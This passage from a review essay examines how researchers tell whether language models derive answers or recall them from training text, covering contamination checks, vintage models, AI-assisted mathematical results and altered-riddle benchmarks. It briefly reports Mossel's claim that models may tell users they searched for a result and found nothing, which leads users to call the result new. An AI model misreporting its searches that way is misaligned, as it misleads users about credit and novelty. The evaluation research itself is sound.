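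In an early version of the experiment, the models wrote their notes without running any code, and the notes were guesses. Gao and Bi then refused to accept a note until the model had run at least three pieces of code. The stronger model found the F1 condition only after this change. It had a Python interpreter, up to 24 messages, and instructions that forced it to look at the data, so the result doesn't show that the model would have explored the problems unprompted or could have found the theorem by thought alone.

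### Why the two abilities need separate scores

Using a theorem is derivation in the sense defined earlier, but finding one means working back from a set of answers to the rule behind them. That is closer to what Beckmann and Queloz call fluid understanding.

A model can have one ability without the other. On F2, the solver reached 82% with the theorem, while the much larger model that studied the examples never found a usable version of it. Testing only discovery would have suggested that these models could do nothing with F2. In Dou and colleagues' benchmark, models from late 2025 also scored about six percentage points lower when they had to find laws in data than when the document stated the rules. All of those scores were low, with the best model solving 23.7% of tasks overall, but the marking was strict. A task counted as solved only if the answer met all of its criteria, which averaged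 nearly 17 per task and included some about formatting.

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of products from groups, which are sets with an associative operation that has a neutral element and can always be undone. The symbols changed their meaning from one list to the next, so the models could not store the products in their weights. The models learned to complete lists from groups they had never seen. They did worse on quasigroups, the class that includes ∗, in which every equation a∗x = b has exactly one solution but brackets may matter. One component of the trained model looked for the same two symbols in reverse order and copied their product, even for operations where the order matters. The models had learned rules that worked for most of their training examples, and some of those rules were shortcuts that a trap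 item would expose.

The best way to measure derivation is to state the premises and ask for their consequences. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a program, Algebrarium, that does this automatically. The user specifies a set of elements, some operations and the rules they obey, and the program generates calculations and equations to solve. An evaluator could produce thousands of questions about operations like ∗ this way, each with a fresh definition, and keep those where ignoring the brackets gives the wrong answer.

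Gao and Bi's conclusions rest on a few artificial families from probability and combinatorics, open Qwen models and three notes per condition. The theorems were new, but their proofs use standard techniques, so the models may have remembered the method even though they could not have remembered the result. The larger limitation here is that the planted families have no famous answer. Nobody has written about beads that change colour as they jump, so the solver had no stored result to choose over the correct one. Its success shows that it can derive an answer when it has no specific result to recall, but not that it would still do so if its training text contained a well-known answer to a very similar question. Testing that requires a framework in which the familiar answer and the correct one differ.

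## Checking whether the answer was already in the training text

An invented operation has no published answers, but most tests of language models use questions about real subjects, and somebody may have already published the answers. An evaluator then needs to know whether those answers were in the model's training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so researchers mostly rely on indirect checks, and the weaker checks miss many answers that were in it.

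### Completing and restoring questions

The weakest check is to give the model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. If it continues a long and unusual question word for word, the question was almost certainly in its training text. The evaluator learns little from a failure, because this check, like the copying test that Merullo and colleagues used, detects only verbatim storage. The training text may have included a translation of the question, or a blog post that explained the answer in other words.

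Masking can test whether a model has memorized a multiple-choice question. The evaluator hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it to write the missing one. Knowing the subject isn't enough to work out which wrong answers the examiner made up, so an exact match suggests that the model memorized the question. The exception is when the options form a pattern that makes the missing one easy to guess, such as 16 after 2, 4 and 8.

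### A contamination study of six models

Reddy and Karmakar (2026) combined masking with two other checks in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*. They used 513 questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam for language models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, all well behind the strongest models of 2026.

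In one task of the masking experiment, the model had to restore a hidden wrong option. In the other, it had to fill in a single long word missing from the question. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as memorised if the model produced at least half the words of the hidden option or the exact missing word. On this measure, the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average.

Much of that figure could be ordinary guessing. A reader who has never seen the question "Which organ pumps ___ round the body?" will still write "blood". Reddy and Karmakar compared the missing-word results with a chance rate of about 0.002%, roughly the chance of picking the word blindly from a whole vocabulary. A fairer comparison would be how often the same models restore words in questions written after their training, which the study does not include. Guessing is a less likely explanation when a model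 restores a wrong answer option exactly, as the six models did for 14.2% of the questions on average.

The web search gave a similar figure. Reddy and Karmakar searched for the opening of each question and flagged it if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. The rate was 18.1% in science and technology subjects and reached 66.7% in philosophy, though that was only six of nine questions. A model's training text may not include a given web page, and a search engine misses much of what developers collect, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

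They also estimate that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points to the models' scores, depending on the category. They multiplied each category's reported accuracy by its contaminated share and then by a fixed 0.4, so the estimate for science and technology is 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 ≈ 0.054. To measure the effect instead, they would have had to compare the models' accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

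For the last check, GPT-4o reworded 100 other MMLU questions so that they described the key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and in law and ethics it fell by 19.8 points. A model that had memorized the original wording would lose accuracy this way, but so would a model that knew the subject and sometimes failed to work out who or what a description referred to.

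The numbers also have problems. In Reddy and Karmakar's breakdown by subject, average accuracy on the original questions is 66.0%, not 61.5%, which would make the drop 11.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, barely better than guessing among four options. It also restored no options or missing words exactly, while the other five models restored many. This is more likely to come from a fault in how Reddy and Karmakar collected or marked its answers than from a diffuse kind of memorisation, which is their explanation.

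### Searching the training text

Searching the training text itself is better, if the developer has published it. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, names IBM's Granite models as a rare case in which the data, the training procedure and the model are all public. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training text of its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool searches that text for passages that match a model's answer word for word. With an open model, an evaluator could search for the banana-peel variant of the Monty Hall problem and learn whether the model could have recalled the answer 1/2.

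A search of the training text can miss a paraphrase or a translation. A match shows only that the passage was in that text, not that the model's answer came from it. The biggest limitation is that no developer of the strongest models allows such a search.

### Using only material dated after training

The strongest check is to ask questions about material created after the developer stopped collecting text. This check works on closed models, and it rules out paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies.

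The evaluator has to know the cutoff date for every round of training, which is difficult when a developer keeps updating a model under the same name. The evaluator must also ensure that the model cannot search the web. A harder problem is that the answer to a new question may already have been published. An exam written last week may test a theorem from the nineteenth century, and some of the proofs in First Proof's second batch closely followed published papers.

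### Mossel's argument

Mossel contrasts the view that language models reason their way to new scientific results with the view that they reproduce other people's work without credit, which in science is plagiarism. Which view fits a given output depends on whether the training text contains something nearly the same, and outsiders cannot search that text. Mossel concludes that claims of reasoning fail the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation.

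He adds that developers update their models, so nobody can repeat the original experiment. Reports of discoveries usually leave out the conversation with the model, and readers can't tell how much the human contributed. They also tend to leave out the failed attempts. Models may even make the problem worse by telling users that they searched for a result and could not find it, which encourages the users to call it new. For any discovery credited to an AI system, Mossel wants four things made public:

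1. The exact code used to train the model.
2. The full training data, in a form that people can search.
3. The model's architecture and weights.
4. The complete record of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

He considers the training data the most important of these. The record of prompts is the easiest to do without, because researchers can run their own experiments.

Mossel's worry is justified for obscure results. If a model supplies a small lemma for a specialist paper, the lemma may come from a thesis that hardly anyone has read, and searching the public literature can't rule that out. Full access to the training data might not be enough either, since Mossel notes that a result in another language or formulation would be hard to find even in open data.

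Some claims of reasoning can still be decided. Suppose an evaluator defines an operation on the numbers 0 to 6 by filling in a table of 49 entries, each drawn at random from those seven numbers. There are 7⁴⁹ possible tables, or about 2.6 × 10⁴¹. A training text of a hundred trillion tokens could hold only about two trillion of them, so the chance that it included this one would be less than one in 10²⁸. The evaluator then asks for 20 long calculations with the table. Each has seven possible answers, so the chance of guessing all 20 correctly is about one in 8 × 10¹⁶. If the model gets them all right, its training text cannot have supplied the answers, whatever else it contains.

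This settles only a modest claim, because looking up products in a table is not a scientific discovery. But it shows that an evaluator can sometimes know enough about a closed training text without seeing it, since the argument requires only an upper limit on what the text could contain.

### Models trained only on old texts

Another way to limit a model's training text is to use only old documents. A model trained only on text written up to 1930 cannot recall a discovery made in 1936. Several groups have built such models, often called vintage models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918. It also lists others, including Ranke-4B and the ChronoGPT series, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud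 and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | End of 1930 |

A model can only be tested on discoveries made after its training text ends. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie cannot be used to test this because its training text runs to 1930, when both of Einstein's theories and quantum mechanics were already in print. A cutoff of 1913 excludes general relativity but not special relativity or the early quantum theory. Testing for those requires a cutoff around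 1900, like that of the model built by Michael Hla.

Levine and colleagues suggest later targets for Talkie, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1935 helicopter patent. The results they report come from a less ambitious test. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text Python programming problems, with a few example functions in the prompt and 100 tries at each problem. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, though their performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples.

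In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model was asked to write the decoding function, and did so by changing one plus sign to a minus. Its training text dates from before 1931, when Python did not exist, so it cannot have memorized this program. Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but the line the model changed has only two plus signs, and a model that changed signs at random would probably find the correct program within 100 tries.

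Later facts also leaked into the training text. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, but an earlier, smaller Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers' filtering program missed some documents containing anachronisms. Such documents get in when a catalogue gives the wrong date for a modern book, or when an old book has a later introduction or footnotes. Modern transcription software also tends to insert modern facts into the text it reads from scanned pages.

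Training Talkie to hold a conversation also exposed it to modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers and trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the smaller version wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues guarded against such influence by restricting the answers in TypewriterLM's conversational training to words found in its historical sources. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check whether the model's knowledge stops at its cutoff.

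How much a leak matters depends on the question. Leaked text about the United Nations wouldn't help Talkie write Python, but a single encyclopedia entry on Turing could spoil a test of whether it can reinvent his ideas about computation.

### Can a model invent the premises?

Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction from them. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models can do the deduction but not the jump.

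Einstein based special relativity on two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and these observers all measure the same speed of light. The postulates don't follow from any earlier premise, but anyone who accepts them can derive that a clock moving at speed v runs at √(1 − v²/c²) times the rate of a clock at rest, where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the factor is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the moving clock advances 0.8 seconds for every second on the clock at rest.

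Zahavy's main example is general relativity. He argues that Einstein could not have found it by looking for patterns in data, because Newton's theory of gravity matched almost every measurement and the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein must therefore have used abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact, and he did this by imagining physical situations. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step and proposes connecting them to simulations of the physical world.

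Zahavy also concedes that a modern model could plausibly do the deductive work if it started from Einstein's assumptions. That is derivation as defined here, so his argument is no reason to doubt that models derive answers. His claim about what models cannot do is harder to assess, because the history of one discovery can show how a person reached new axioms but not what a language model is unable to do. A vintage model would be the natural test, but the current ones are too weak for a failure to be strong evidence. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

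### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

Solving an open problem is good evidence that a model derived the answer only if the problem is actually unsolved. That can be hard to know, as OpenAI discovered in October 2025.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Scientific American reports that another mathematician, Sawhney, asked ChatGPT about one of them and learned that a solution was already in the literature. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In a post he later deleted, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough'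 Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

Olson writes that the model had taken answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. But by Sawhney's account, the model's response to him indicated that there was a reference. People made the false claim of novelty. It is also unclear whether the model retrieved the answers from its weights, because Scientific American describes the process as a souped-up literature search.

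The episode is also a counterexample to Mossel's conclusion about refutability. OpenAI claimed that its model had produced new solutions, and Bloom refuted the claim by pointing to the old ones, without needing GPT-5's training text or a transcript. Anyone who finds an earlier publication can refute a claim that a result is new, and more people are likely to know of such a publication when the problem is better known.

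Testers therefore need to search the literature before giving a model a problem, even if a list labels it "open". This applies to benchmarks such as FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI built from Erdős problems. When the benchmark launched, Bloom's site listed 652 of 1,217 problems as unsolved. Scientific American reports that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved between October 2025 and the launch. Most of this help was literature search, but in many cases models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with mathematicians.

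### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a finer grid does better. In a grid with spacing 1, the moves (5, 0), (3, 4), (4, 3) and their variants lead from any point to 12 others at a distance of 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 points one unit away.

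A distance of √1105 does better still, giving 32 moves, because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 and each extra prime of this kind doubles the number. But longer distances need bigger grids, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and for almost 80 years most experts agreed.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or give it a system for searching through proof strategies.

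Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the model's proof and wrote a simpler version. Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is the square root of −1. He kept that number system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems.

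The training text contained a famous answer, that Erdős was probably right, but the model reached the opposite one. Gao and Bi's planted theorems could not provide a case like this. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, read the model's reasoning and found that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, admits that he had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it.

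The model borrowed most of its methods. Alon and colleagues trace a central counting step to an idea that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that the required sequence of number systems exists, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already proved stronger results about such sequences than the model needed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new.

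Alon and colleagues say the new idea is to solve this problem by letting the number systems grow without limit. Sawin explains why an expert might have dismissed it. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any single larger system and following Erdős's method only gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size and made no progress. He had considered increasing the size, but found it a daunting approach that often fails.

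Gowers suggests a way to measure how much a proof adds to what experts already know. If the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof takes k bits to write down, an expert with no hints could try all 2ᵏ possible series. The difficulty is therefore roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the hints. "Look for a counterexample" would be a one-bit hint, but it is worth more here because so few people expected one. Another hint, from Sawin, is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated work on a related problem about distances.

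A short series of hints would mean that the model needed few new ideas, but it would not show that the model recalled the proof, because the literature did not contain the hints in that order or apply them to this problem. Gowers's measure is only a sketch, but it is more useful than asking whether the result is "really" new, because it separates the ideas that experts could look up from those that somebody had to supply.

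Two of Mossel's complaints apply here. OpenAI has published only a summary of the model's reasoning, titled *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, and not the original record. And Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. Those failures matter for judging how reliably models can solve such problems, but they don't affect whether this proof was new or remembered. The missing record matters more for credit. Wood notes that the model's paper fails to cite closely related earlier work. She would assume that a human author who did this hadn't known the work, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

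### The Jacobian conjecture and VP ≠ VNP

According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), is also a polynomial map.

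In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

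*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) contains accidental evidence about what such models had read. Shortly after the counterexample was announced, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before somebody found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open, which matches older texts about the conjecture. This is only weak evidence that the training text did not contain the counterexample, because a model can fail to produce something it has read, and Cook doesn't say which version of Claude he used. Stronger evidence is that nobody has produced an earlier counterexample, even though the conjecture is one of the best known in algebraic geometry. It is less clear how Alpöge, Mathew and Claude Fable divided the work, and a full transcript would help show this.

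Both of these results are counterexamples. Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes his later comment that the most notable mathematical results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples.

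That pattern no longer holds. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. The problem concerns two similar quantities computed from a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of larger tables. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. A proof must rule out every such method, so a model cannot succeed by finding one lucky example. Both proofs have versions for Lean, another proof checker.

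The proofs are the evidence of derivation, because nobody had published them. The conclusion that VP and VNP differ would not be evidence on its own, since most specialists already believed it and a model could have repeated that belief from its training text. With the unit distance conjecture, even the answer "false" went against the literature.

### The claim that architecture rules such results out

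Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models cannot reliably go beyond their training text, however large they become. A task lies beyond what they call the novelty horizon if it needs information from after the model's training, causal reasoning that the training text does not encode, or an output outside the convex hull of the training text. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, so the hull of 2 and 10 contains 6 but not 12. Kimuya and colleagues include mathematical theorems among the laws that an output may have to satisfy, so their limit applies to proofs as well as to physics.

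The researchers asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write programs that would generate measurements from a short circuit containing diodes, then compared the results with real measurements. The generated voltages and currents obeyed Ohm's law almost perfectly, with typical deviations of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms in the real data. The program had calculated one quantity from the other, whereas real instruments measure each with its own error. The mistake persisted when the researchers gave the model a full description of the procedure. But a bad simulation of one circuit cannot establish a limit on every task, and inventing realistic measurement errors is very different from proving a theorem.

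The disproof in the unit distance result is a problem for Kimuya and colleagues whichever side of the horizon it falls on. If it lies beyond the horizon, a model has crossed it. If it lies within the horizon because all its parts were known, then the horizon doesn't prevent models from settling famous open problems. Their definition doesn't determine which is true, because they never specify how to represent a proof as a point, which is necessary to tell whether it falls inside the hull.

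Kimuya and colleagues could reply that the limit applies only to what models do reliably, and that one success among an unknown number of failures is not reliable. This would weaken their claim considerably, because it allows models to make discoveries as long as they also fail often. They could also reply that OpenAI's model may have a different architecture, since OpenAI has not published it. That would weaken the claim considerably too, because the limit would then apply only to older designs, although they present it as covering future models that still learn by predicting the next token.

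They also write that anything a model produces is a recombination or interpolation of patterns from its training. Recombination is compatible with derivation, because every proof combines known rules and earlier results in a new order. Interpolation in the sense of a weighted average is not compatible with it, because averaging two published proofs does not generally produce a third, and proof checkers such as Isabelle and Lean would reject an argument with even one invalid step.

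## Altering a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong

An evaluator can make a famous problem a good test of derivation by changing a fact that the answer depends on. Without the change, a model can recall the published solution. The Monty Hall problem, for example, still looks familiar if the host opens a door at random, but the published answer no longer follows from the premises.

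### How a matched pair works

In an old riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish, and one of the fathers says there is one for each of them. The solution is that they are only three people, a grandfather, his son and his grandson. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the catch to four fish, so there must be four people and the riddle has no trick. A model that recalls the published solution will still answer "a grandfather, a father and a son", which is wrong because one fish each would make only three.

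The two versions form a matched pair. They share their subject, their length and almost all their words, so none of these can explain a difference in accuracy. Before running the test, the evaluator works out the correct answer to each version and the wrong answer that recall would produce for the altered one. The second prediction does the same job as the stored wrong answers in Ran and colleagues' trap items. It allows the evaluator to read the results as follows:

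| Original problem | Altered problem | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model used the changed fact, unless its training text included the altered version too |
| Right | Gives the original's answer | Retrieval failure |
| Right | Wrong in some other way | A slip, a misreading or a harder problem |
| Wrong | Right | The model didn't know or find the published solution, but could work out the altered version |
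| Wrong | Wrong | The model can't solve this kind of problem, so the pair is uninformative about recall |

An altered problem can reveal recall only if the remembered answer is definitely wrong for it. In another of the riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. A horse called Sunday can also leave town on a Monday, so the remembered answer still fits, and Fascendini and colleagues accepted it in their main analysis. The fish pair is much better for detecting recall.

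### Changes that should not affect the answer

An evaluator can also reword a problem without changing its facts, as Reddy and Karmakar did with exam questions. A model that fails only the reworded version may have memorised the original, or it may only be sensitive to the wording. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in medical exam questions changed 59.1% of a model's answers. A model that remembered the correct treatment could have picked it in any position, so these changes are poor evidence of recall and suggest instead that the model is sensitive to the form of the question.

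Success on a paraphrase is even less informative. It shows that the model can still give the answer when the wording changes, but a stored answer would also be correct. Altered problems test whether the answer depends on the premises.

The paraphrase is still useful as a control. If a model fails both the altered version and a paraphrase that changes the same number of words but not the answer, the editing itself may have confused the model.

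### Changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this approach on a larger scale by changing the rules of 11 tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47 in base 9, we add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 83. A model that adds in base 10 will answer 82. The sum 12 + 34 would not separate the two methods, because the answer is 46 in both bases.

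In other tasks, the models had to find chords on a retuned guitar, or use a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and three other models of the time consistently did worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. But on most tasks the models still did better than chance, so some of their ability carried over.

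A model could fail such a test because it overlooked the new rule or didn't understand it. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question about each rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has overlooked or misunderstood the rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the main tasks, which suggests that it understood the rules but couldn't apply them reliably.

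Familiarity mattered even among the unusual rules. The models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the others, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. Models that did well under the ordinary rules also tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model. The scores are too old to describe current models, but the comprehension check is still worth copying.

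### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave both versions of each riddle, 60 items in all, to nine models, some from 2026 and some older. Each model answered every item ten times and was asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who independently marked 240 of them. The researchers also tested 100 adults, who each answered three original riddles and three altered ones on paper with no time limit.

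The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones.

| | Riddles completed almost word for word | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
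| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

These are plain averages. In a statistical analysis that allows for differences between the riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 98.8% to 30.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro falls only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

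Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% treated the riddle as a trick question, but those answers weren't necessarily recalled. A model could have misjudged the question and made up a new pun instead of retrieving the original riddle's solution. Fascendini and colleagues recorded whether each answer was literal or inventive, but they didn't count how many wrong answers matched the original solution.

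The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but they found that some riddles had other valid solutions and accepted those in the main analysis. Under the original marking scheme, the models still did much worse on the altered riddles, and people still did much better on them, with 77.4% against 36.7%.

### The completion test

The first column of numbers comes from a separate memory test. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A program scored the continuation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the real text, and a score of at least 0.8 counted as almost word for word. A shorter opening often makes it unclear which riddle it is, while a longer one leaves little to complete except a closing question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess.

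Whether models could complete a riddle depended heavily on how famous it was. All nine models could complete one about an echo, but there were others that none could complete. The test probably missed some riddles that the models had memorized, since Qwen3.5 397B closely paraphrased many but reproduced only one almost exactly.

Fascendini and colleagues then compared these similarity scores with accuracy for each riddle and model. When a model's similarity score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A model with an otherwise 50% chance of success would therefore have about a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered version.

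The opposite effects on the original and altered riddles are the study's strongest evidence of retrieval. A stored solution would help a model with the original and hinder it on the altered version. If the altered riddles were simply harder or more awkward, memorising the originals should make no difference. If the models that remembered the originals best were just the most capable, they should do better on both versions.

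This is only a correlation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and got 86% of the altered ones right, so a model can have memorized a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly.

None of the nine models used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers switched this mode off for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept timing out. The request for a one-sentence explanation also discouraged the models from working through the problem in their answers. The results therefore apply to quick answers, and the same models might do much better if they could check their first idea.

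### Invented facts in familiar articles

A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that models gave the remembered answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) checked this directly in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and prepared 12 questions about each. They produced ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its names, dates and numbers. If an article mentioned 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 dead, the replacement numbers also had to add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. Nearly half of the questions and answers needed changes.

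In one fictitious article, Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and the Sovereign Pact Stability Council forms in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11. The article contains everything needed to answer, and the researchers told the models to use nothing else.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. On other questions, which had the same answer in both versions, only three models showed a clear fall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall scores, with 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate was nearly 1.8 times as high on the fictitious articles.

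Each fictitious question has a real counterpart, so Tighidet and colleagues could count how often a wrong answer matched the correct answer for the real article. They report rates between 1.0% and 3.2% on the reasoning questions.

These rates probably understate the amount of recall because, according to an appendix, they are averaged over all questions, and a question the model never got wrong counts as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.0% over 300 questions, each with ten fictitious versions. Depending on how its 325 errors were spread across the questions, about 6 to 60 of them could have been remembered answers. Even 60 is less than a fifth of the errors, so most were not retrieval failures.

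Memory could still explain the gap by raising scores on the real articles. A model that misreads a passage about the Apollo programme may still answer correctly because it knows the facts. It loses this help when the facts are new, so a matched pair can show a large gap even if the model never gives a remembered answer to the altered version. Unfamiliar names may also be harder to keep track of. Tighidet and colleagues leave the cause open. For one model whose training text they could search, they found no clear link between how often an article's names appeared there and how much accuracy fell.

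The invented names might also have prevented recall by giving the models nothing to recognise. To test this, the researchers kept the famous names and changed only the numbers and dates. The reported rate of remembered answers was still only about 2% to 3% in the four models they tested. They also varied the share of details they replaced. Accuracy was usually lowest at 50% to 80%, as we might expect if familiar and invented facts conflict, but it was less than one point higher when they replaced all the details.

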